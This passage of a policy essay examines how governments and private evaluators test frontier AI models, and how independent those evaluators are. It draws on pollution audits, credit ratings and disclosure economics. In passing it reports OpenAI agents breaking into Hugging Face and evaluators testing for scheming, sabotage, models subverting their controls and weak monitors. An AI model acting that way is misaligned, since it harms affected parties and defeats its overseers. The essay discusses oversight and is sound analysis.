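| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CAISI uses item response theory, a technique from school testing, to combine such results. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek V4's odds of success, so it should solve about 93% of the time a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half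 the time.

On this scale, DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with models only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 did worst on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report.

The result also depends on how the scores are weighted. CAISI gives each of the five subjects equal weight, so the single benchmarks for hacking and abstract reasoning each count as much as the three mathematics tests combined. A plain average of the nine scores puts DeepSeek V4 about 5 points behind Opus 4.6, while an average by subject puts it about 8 points behind. CAISI's choice is defensible because every model scores close to the maximum in mathematics, so those tests no longer separate them. Still, the "eight months" figure comes from one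 reasonable way of measuring the gap, and others are possible.

In July, CAISI turned to another Chinese developer, Z.ai. For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the model's weights and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks, it scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking questions but none of ten longer tasks that involved developing an attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

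Later that month, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while leading American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The American models could run any code on the target in an average of 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the American models step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had completed it in earlier tests.

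The institutes published the Kimi K3 results a week after the model's release, and the work shows signs of haste. Kimi K3's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish an assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, which would probably produce more rushed reports based on limited testing.

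On 17 September, CAISI published an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October and found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### Whether a national tester can be fair

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and its superiors have openly taken sides. When the first DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The Chinese journal 文化纵横 objects more broadly that American talk of security threats from Chinese AI serves to lobby the state to hold China back. It makes this argument in its introduction to a translation of the think tank's report,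 carried in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026).

CAISI has a good defense of its capability scores. It committed to its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 before it had the results, so it could not pick the ones where DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science test to check that it was running the model properly. Anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and repeat the public tests. But outsiders cannot repeat PortBench, one of the tests where DeepSeek V4 fell furthest behind.

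CAISI has also published findings favorable to Chinese developers. By May 2026 it had found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, although in 2025 it had reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best at similar performance. It also found that none of the publicly available attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2. Its decision to publish these results suggests that promoting American AI is not its only aim.

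A biased official could push a capability score in either direction. One who wants to show that America is winning would like Chinese models to score low, while one who wants tighter controls on chip exports would like them to look alarmingly strong.

A second government has found a similar gap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 four to seven months behind the leading closed models on hacking. CAISI had matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Britain is a US ally and runs joint tests with CAISI, so its results are a useful but not fully independent check. The same numbers from a Chinese or Swiss institute would be stronger evidence.

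The objection applies more strongly to the safeguard comparisons. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' external filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 from its weights alone. It did not test Z.ai's own service, and acknowledged that doing so might have given different results, especially on security and safeguards. As with the Artificial Analysis ranking, the results are more useful for estimating what a criminal could do with the model than for judging how carefully Z.ai safeguards its paid service.

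A national interest also influences which questions the tester asks. The first DeepSeek report measured how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found four times as many in DeepSeek's answers as in those of the American models. The AI Action Plan tells CAISI to look for foreign influence in foreign models, and the report has no matching test for American narratives. Such a report could give a lopsided picture even if every number in it were correct.

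### What the developer gains and what the tester needs

American developers have good reason to agree to government testing. Skilled government testers attack their products to find flaws, and usually tell only the developer and other officials what they find. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent could have become a public scandal if criminals had found them first. Developers can still release a model if the tests go badly.

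Cooperation also earns a developer some goodwill, which is useful when the same government is a customer and can make trouble in other ways. Anthropic's position in 2026 shows why a company may want that goodwill. Tom's Hardware reported that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Two lawsuits were still unresolved in May. Anthropic nonetheless renegotiated its agreement with CAISI and continued to take part. The administration was also reportedly considering mandatory reviews that spring, which gave every developer another reason to show that the voluntary system worked.

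Being tested may help a developer sell its models. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to support evaluation when agencies choose AI through a federal programme called USAi. If a good evaluation helps win federal contracts, developers will care about it much more than about a private report.

Companies can also use CAISI's findings against a competitor. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cited CAISI's September assessment alongside its own tests, in which GLM-5.3's safeguards did much worse than Claude's. Z.ai had no agreement with CAISI and no comparable way to get a government assessment of Claude.

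CAISI publishes no ranking of American developers, so its tests do little to make them compete on safety. Customers never see the private results and cannot reward the company that does best. An advantage of this privacy is that developers gain little by gaming the tests. Some comparisons are public, because the reports on Chinese models list OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores side by side as reference points. Google and xAI are missing from the score tables for DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. In July 2026, NIST launched a separate programme to test and compare models' performance, but its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

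CAISI needs developers to keep submitting models. Suppose it publishes a damning report on one unreleased model, and the developer stops submitting them. The public learns about that model, but CAISI loses early access to the next five. An official who cares about safety could therefore reasonably decide to keep quiet every time, even if the developer never makes a threat.

The published record fits that worry. Most of the individual model assessments that CAISI has announced since 2025 concern Chinese models, whose developers have not given it access that they could withdraw. The reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 date from the institute's first year of agreements. But this may be because CAISI has orders to publish on Chinese models, while its work with American developers involves trade secrets, unreleased products and sometimes classified material. UK AISI also relies on developers'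 consent and has published hacking scores for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview by name, so dependence does not always stop a tester from publishing. Those scores made the models look powerful, though. A government report that a major American developer's safeguards were worse than its rivals' would put much more strain on the relationship between developer and tester.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they chose. This is overstated, because CAISI also tests models and is not a vendor that companies chose. But CAISI's findings mostly stay inside the government, so the claim is close to true for anyone outside it trying to judge an American model.

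CAISI depends on the White House as well as on the companies. As of May 2026, Congress had not given it a permanent basis in law, so an administration can redirect it with little warning. Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up his Anthropic equity to become its director, and officials pushed him out after four days. According to Tom's Hardware, citing *The Washington Post*, the White House was concerned about his ties to Anthropic. Some concern is fair, since the director of a testing body should not favour a former employer. But most people who know how to test these models have worked for the companies that build them. Anthropic was also in an open dispute with the administration at the time, and a rival developer might wonder whether its own relations with the administration could affect who examines its models.

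## Private evaluators that serve several developers

Private evaluators publish much more about individual American developers than CAISI does. In 2026 METR tested new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Its staff also spent three weeks attacking each company's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found new weaknesses in both, according to METR's *Updates*. But an evaluator can do this work only if the company gives it access, and the company usually chooses the evaluator, sets the terms and offers to pay.

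### What the evaluators do

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced models. It measures what models can do unaided, reviews developers' risk reports and investigates accidents. METR has worked on pilot risk assessments with Amazon and the four companies in the 2026 pilot.

Apollo Research specialises in testing AI models for scheming. Developers bring it in before a launch and publish its findings in the system card, the safety document released with a new model. In July 2026, Apollo compared GPT-5.6 with other recent OpenAI models on deception and sabotage. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, investigates incidents and builds tools for understanding how models behave.

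OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how such work was usually arranged a year earlier. Some evaluators ran their own tests on early versions of a model. Others reviewed OpenAI's methods, which made sense when an experiment was too expensive to repeat. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a criminal might achieve with it. Evaluators suggested changes to the procedure, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

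The evaluators signed confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved anything they published. Its sample contract treated whatever an evaluator discovered with an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. The contract also made its own terms confidential, so readers of a favourable report could not easily tell what the evaluator had agreed to leave out.

OpenAI offered to pay all its evaluators, in money or free use of its models, and never made payment depend on the result. Some evaluators declined payment. The rule against paying for results prevents outright bribery, but an evaluator that wants another contract still has a reason to please the company.

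### Why evaluators want to work inside the company

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do serious damage in that time. The danger also depends on how the company monitors the model and responds to bad behaviour, which outsiders cannot learn by questioning the model. Apollo gives the example of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. That problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders normally test.

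Apollo's solution is the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with nearly the same access as an employee. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding assessors, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Both promises went well beyond the minimum information that the Frontier Model Forum recommends sharing in its report on third-party assessments. The Forum's members are the companies being tested, so its advice gives a lot of weight to protecting their secrets.

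*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) distinguishes between an evaluator's access to the model, information about it, and time to work, and proposes three levels of access. At the first, the evaluator can only send the model questions and gets very little background. At the second, called grey-box access, it sees some of the model's workings and gets substantial information. At the third, it can examine the model's internals and gets comprehensive information about how the developer built and tested the model. More access makes an evaluator less likely to miss a danger, but creates more opportunities for leaks.

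OpenAI published its own principles for safety assessors in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they cover four areas of work. In one, assessors would examine OpenAI's safety cases, its structured arguments that it manages a given risk adequately, to check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions and whether training rewarded deception. In another, assessors with grey-box access would test whether safeguards withstand attacks. Companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

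These are good questions, and some are uncomfortable for a developer, but the company that wrote them will also answer them.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced METR's new access on 15 October 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* describes the main conditions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give the clearest accounts of OpenAI's terms.

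| Clause | METR at Anthropic | Transluce and Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff, with ongoing access | Transluce for six weeks; six Apollo staff for four months |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, test results and documents |
| Scope | Anthropic's models and safety practices | Transluce examines OpenAI's alignment tests; Apollo looks for models that subvert their controls |
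| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Delay | METR published a week after an eleven-week stay | OpenAI can ask for time to fix problems |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | The assessors write their own reports, but Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
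| Payment | None, but METR uses Anthropic's models free | None for Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs |

Anthropic's access is broader. Transluce wrote that its arrangement "is not comparable to" employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of partners but agreed that the pilot was much more restrictive than promised. He also noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting a later, weaker commitment to the White House and did not mention Altman's promise.

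Some of OpenAI's other terms are stronger than they first appear. Transluce can ask for more access as it goes. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, so OpenAI will face some embarrassment if it refuses. Transluce can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has authority over the company and will get the full report, including anything redacted from the public version.

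The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the weakest part of Transluce's deal. Embedding an evaluator is valuable largely because dangerous behaviour can appear before release, and Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. If that model behaves worst, the public report will have to leave out its results.

Apollo has agreed to a similar restriction. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, it can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake or grudge. It also means that a worried engineer's account may never reach the public, though Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

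METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries things and gets rewarded for success. OpenAI chose the run, but METR will set its own priorities within it and look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed.

Goodfire has the least independent role. Its staff will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire would not really be acting as an outside auditor.

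### What happened when METR used its access

METR published its first major report under high access on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. They guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

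In a companion report, METR disagreed with Anthropic on a question that mattered to the company, whether its models had crossed its early warning threshold for the risk that AI will automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably have left this out.

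Anthropic's redactions made it hard for readers to check METR's reasoning, though. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. It also said Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is wider than the set categories in the October announcement.

A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report because it could help rival developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The reply is candid, but legislators still have to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic could have offered to let a few committee advisers read the evidence under a confidentiality agreement, much as METR's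 staff did.

### What happens when the tested firm picks and pays the tester

Economists tested this conflict of interest directly in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. The state required heavily polluting factories to get an environmental audit every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change those rules for 233 factories, picked at random from 473 (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

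For these factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated the measurements at a random sample of sites. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended partly on how well its readings matched these repeat measurements. The other 240 factories kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit on particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, while independent measurements found that about 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

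The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the terms of the job explain the improvement better than differences in the auditors' characters. Factories under the new rules also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the worst polluters cut the most.

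The experiment changed assignment, payment and re-checks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A scheme that copied only the common pool might work less well.

Credit ratings are a closer comparison to AI testing because the market has only a few major raters. Companies that issue bonds now pay the agencies that rate them, but investors paid until Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

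More competition between rating agencies can make this worse, because an issuer that dislikes one agency's rating can go to another. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch, the third large agency, gained market share, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well.

Ratings seem to improve when a rater with a different source of income covers the same company. Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, found that Standard & Poor's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, which investors pay, began to cover it. An agency that inflates a rating looks worse when another agency with no reason to inflate rates the same company.

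### How far this carries over to AI

METR and Transluce have removed the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing the developers' money. Donors fund METR, which raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026. Its funding is therefore closer to that of Egan-Jones, a credit rating agency known for charging investors, than to that of Moody's, which mostly charges the issuers it rates. METR also refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies, though it accepts large amounts of free use of those companies' models.

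Anthropic does pay its other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate AI. Anthropic will fund the work directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't yet exist. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, but it is also the largest user of Claude Code, and a consulting firm that builds its AI business on Claude has other reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

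An evaluator that refuses payment is still not independent, because it depends on developers for access, as CAISI does. A developer can also influence who does the work. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company with valuable secrets would want such checks, but it could also use them to keep out critics.

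Working for several rivals may protect an evaluator or weaken it, depending on how the rest react when it criticises one of them. Suppose an evaluator depends on one developer for access worth $5 million a year, and a harsh report carries a 40% risk of losing it. The expected loss is $2 million. If the evaluator instead works for five developers, with access worth $1 million each, and runs the same risk with the one it criticised, the expected loss is only $400,000. But if the report also creates a 10% risk of losing each of the other four, the expected loss doubles to $800,000. If that risk is 40%, the expected loss is $2 million, the same as with one developer.

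Rival developers also have some reason to value an evaluator that is strict with all of them. Anthropic gains little from METR's approval if customers think METR approves of every company. But each developer would still like the evaluator to treat it more leniently than its competitors.

A shared evaluator holds several companies' secrets. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. A serious breach could expose several developers at once and would give all of them a reason to reduce the evaluator's access.

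Gujarat's remedy would be hard to copy in full. An engineer can measure smoke from the same chimney twice and compare the numbers, but evaluators have no equally settled way to measure whether a model might secretly work against its developer, so two honest teams could disagree. Repeating tests would work better for narrower questions, such as how often a known attack breaks a model's safeguards. Even then, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face warned, reproducing a test may require the model's weights, EconoTimes reports.

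Random assignment also requires several auditors who can do the same job. Apollo's specialists in scheming can't easily replace experts in biological weapons, and few groups can do either kind of work. A program could still pick at random from three or four qualified groups in each specialty, or at least stop the developer from choosing among them.

The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI. Gujarat's regulator could penalise factories that exceeded the legal limit, so they had good reason to clean up once auditors reported honestly. No American regulator has the power to stop a developer from releasing a model after a bad report, so better terms could make AI evaluators more truthful without making the models safer.

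### The argument over social ties

Critics also object to evaluators that take no money from developers. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot check Anthropic because it is too small, too close to the company, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

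*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives also see the existing evaluators as too close to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. Some critics object to evaluators' links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in the dangers of AI.

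METR replied that it takes no funding from leading developers, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials added that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well placed to judge its models.

Gyges worries that friends will go easy on Anthropic, while a critic of effective altruism may worry that the same people will exaggerate the danger. METR's reply about money is strong, and its disagreement with Anthropic over the threshold is some evidence against simple favouritism. But METR doesn't address social pressure in its reply, and that pressure matters most when the evidence is ambiguous and the public can't see it, as in the November report. Disclosure helps somewhat, but it would help more if a second team without those ties read the redacted evidence and published its own view.

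Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the resident examiners who work inside banks, but Anthropic can make METR's staff leave, which a bank can't do to its examiners.

### The White House Accord

SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the government that they would bring in outsiders when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. In its October announcement, Anthropic described this as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

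The Accord originally set no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed on several with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

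The dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But the pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that they set no date for finishing the audit. The word "hire" also suggests the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, in which each firm picks and pays its own auditor. Unless the government adds conditions, a company could meet the hiring deadline by choosing a consulting firm that depends on it for other business, limiting the audit to paperwork and keeping the report private, just as another could meet it by giving METR months of access to its training records.

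Some signers may have to change very little. OpenAI already presents its November assessments as part of meeting the Accord, and Anthropic has arrangements with METR and Accenture. For those two, the useful commitments would be about what the auditor can see and publish. The pledge might matter more for a company with no such arrangement, although six companies looking for auditors in the same month will find few with much experience.

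### Proposed remedies

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, proposes a more complete system in which auditors examine the whole company, including its security and internal decisions, as well as its models. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an audit can establish. At the lowest, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they check the company continuously and could detect an attempt to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for all leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

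A public label of this kind would fix a problem with the Accord. Customers who hear that two companies have both hired auditors can't tell whether one auditor spent a week on interviews and the other spent six months inside the company. If one company has a level 1 label and the other a level 2 label, customers can see the difference, and the less thoroughly examined company has a reason to catch up.

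The paper also proposes ways to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with developers, and standard terms of engagement would limit a company's power to shape the audit. Cooling-off periods would restrict staff moves between auditors and the companies they audit. The paper also suggests exploring ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on those companies.

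Disclosure and cooling-off periods, which OpenAI's November protocols already cover, are the easiest of these measures to introduce but probably the weakest. It was common knowledge in Gujarat that the factories paid their auditors, yet the false reports continued. Standard terms would do more, because a developer could no longer offer one evaluator a contract without a veto and another a contract that bans publication. They would also make it harder for a developer to order several assessments and publish only the best. But somebody other than the developers has to write the terms, and an industry body that certified auditors could protect the companies that set it up.

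Changing who pays the evaluators comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. If the six signers of the Accord each paid $20 million a year into a common fund, it would receive $120 million annually, well above the $71 million METR raised in its six-month drive. An independent board could assign evaluators, pay for re-checks and keep paying an evaluator whose report a developer disliked. Anthropic says it favours pooled or government funding and has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators. A fund would still need a rule on access, since a company could pay its share but refuse to admit the evaluator the board assigned.

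## Why some developers take part and others stay out

Almost every arrangement for testing AI models lets the developer refuse. According to a well-known argument in economics, nearly every company will still take part, because customers will assume the worst about any company that refuses.

### The unravelling argument

When sellers know how good their products are and can prove it for free, customers at first assume that a silent seller's product is average, so any seller with a better product gains by proving it. Customers then conclude that the sellers still silent are below average and lower their estimate, which gives the best of those sellers a reason to prove their quality too. This continues until only the worst seller is silent, and customers know it is the worst. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and *Competition and disclosure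 incentives* (Jin, 2005) explains it before testing it on health insurers.

Suppose five AI labs have true safety scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and an honest test would reveal each score exactly. Customers know the five scores but not which lab has which, so they assume that every lab that stays out has the average score of those that stay out. Taking part carries a burden of fees, staff time and the risk of leaks, measured here in the same points as the score. A lab joins if its score minus this burden is higher than the score customers would assume if it stayed out. The table starts with all five labs out and works down from the highest score.

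| Labs still silent | Credit for silence | Next lab to decide | Its gain at no cost | At a cost of 15 | At a cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 90 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| 10, 30, 50, 70 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| 10, 30, 50 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 5 | −5 |
| 10, 30 | 20 | 30 | 10 | −5 | −15 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −15 | −25 |

Suppose five labs would score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a shared safety test, and customers assume that each lab that stays out has the average score of all those that do. If joining costs nothing, the best lab joins because customers then credit it with 90 instead of 50. The other four now average 40, so the lab with 70 joins, and the lab with 50 follows when the average drops to 30. The lab with 30 joins too, because customers would otherwise credit it with 20, the average of its score and the last lab's. The last lab gains nothing by joining, so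 it stays out.

At a cost of 15, the top three labs still join. The lab with 30 would pay 15 to gain 10 points of credit, so it stays silent. Customers then credit both silent labs with 20, twice what the worse one deserves. At a cost of 25, the lab with 50 also drops out, leaving only the top two.

Boyan Jovanovic extended the argument to costly disclosure in 1982 and found the same pattern, in which firms above some threshold disclose and the rest stay quiet. If a test is expensive, decent labs therefore stay out along with bad ones, even when customers are perfectly rational. Customers then can't tell whether a silent lab would score 50 or 10.

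### Where the assumptions fail for AI

The pressure to take part depends on customers noticing when a lab has no published score. Someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday will not wonder who tested it. Suppose half the customers read published scores but draw no conclusion from a missing one, and so assume that any silent lab would score the overall average of 50. Once the top three labs have joined, the attentive half assumes a silent lab would score 20, and the average across all customers is 35. The lab with a score of 30 is then better off staying silent, even though the test is free. This inattention keeps out the same two labs as a testing cost of 15 points.

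Customers also have to care about the test results. If each safety point is worth only 60% as much to them, a cost of 15 deters labs as much as a cost of 25 did before, and the middle lab leaves. Customers may well care a lot about whether a model leaks their data and much less about whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen, because most of that harm would fall on other people.

Silence also looks less bad when a developer can give a plausible reason for it other than a low score, which is the only possible reason in the example. The developer can say that testing would expose trade secrets, that the model is a minor update, or that no qualified evaluator was free. Some of these excuses are true, and customers can rarely check them.

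Jin uses cigarettes to illustrate another problem. A manufacturer whose cigarettes are less addictive than its competitors' may prefer not to advertise this, because it would remind smokers that all cigarettes are addictive. Similarly, an AI company that boasts about how rarely its model helps with nerve agents tells many customers for the first time that models can help with them.

### What American health plans did

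Health maintenance organisations (HMOs) are American insurers that mostly limit their members to a network of doctors. Patients usually can't judge the quality of their medical care, only things like the waiting room. In 1991, a nonprofit called the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA) began reviewing HMOs that applied for accreditation, and it published every decision, including denials. From 1996, it also invited all licensed HMOs to release standard statistics, such as how many women they screened for breast cancer, and the results of a member survey.

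Jin found that by the end of 1998 only 36% of HMOs had applied for accreditation, though they covered 69% of HMO patients. Accreditation cost $10,000 in fees and another $20,000 to $90,000 in preparation. NCQA charged HMOs nothing to take part in the public statistics, though they had to pay to collect data from their doctors. Only about 30% took part each year, so the fee clearly wasn't the main obstacle.

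Jin compared about 3,000 counties over eight years and found that HMOs' decisions to seek accreditation varied with the number of competitors. In the simplest version of the theory, that number doesn't matter. Counties with more HMOs were more likely to have at least one applicant, and they got their first one earlier, but a smaller share of their plans applied. Jin interprets this as plans using accreditation to stand out. Once one plan in a county is known for quality, a competitor may do better by offering a lower price than by building the same reputation. Jin calls the pattern a correlation, since whatever attracts more plans to a county could also affect their decisions.

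Something similar could happen in AI. Anthropic sells itself partly on safety, and a competitor may choose to compete on price, speed or reach instead. If so, adding competitors would not by itself increase the share of developers that accept testing. The comparison is loose, because a few companies build the leading AI models and sell them worldwide, while each county had its own set of plans.

The health plans that kept their data private also seem to have been worse. *Competition and health plan performance* (Scanlon, Swaminathan, Chernew and colleagues, 2005) found that plans that made their data public did significantly better on both the clinical statistics and the member survey. In 2002, Danny McCormick of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found that plans with low scores in one year were more likely to withdraw from publication the next. McCormick accused many HMOs of "misleading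 the public into believing that HMO quality is better than it is", in a statement carried by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance.

The withdrawals distort the average published score. If the two lowest-scoring labs in the earlier example stop publishing, the average rises from 50 to 70 without any lab becoming safer.

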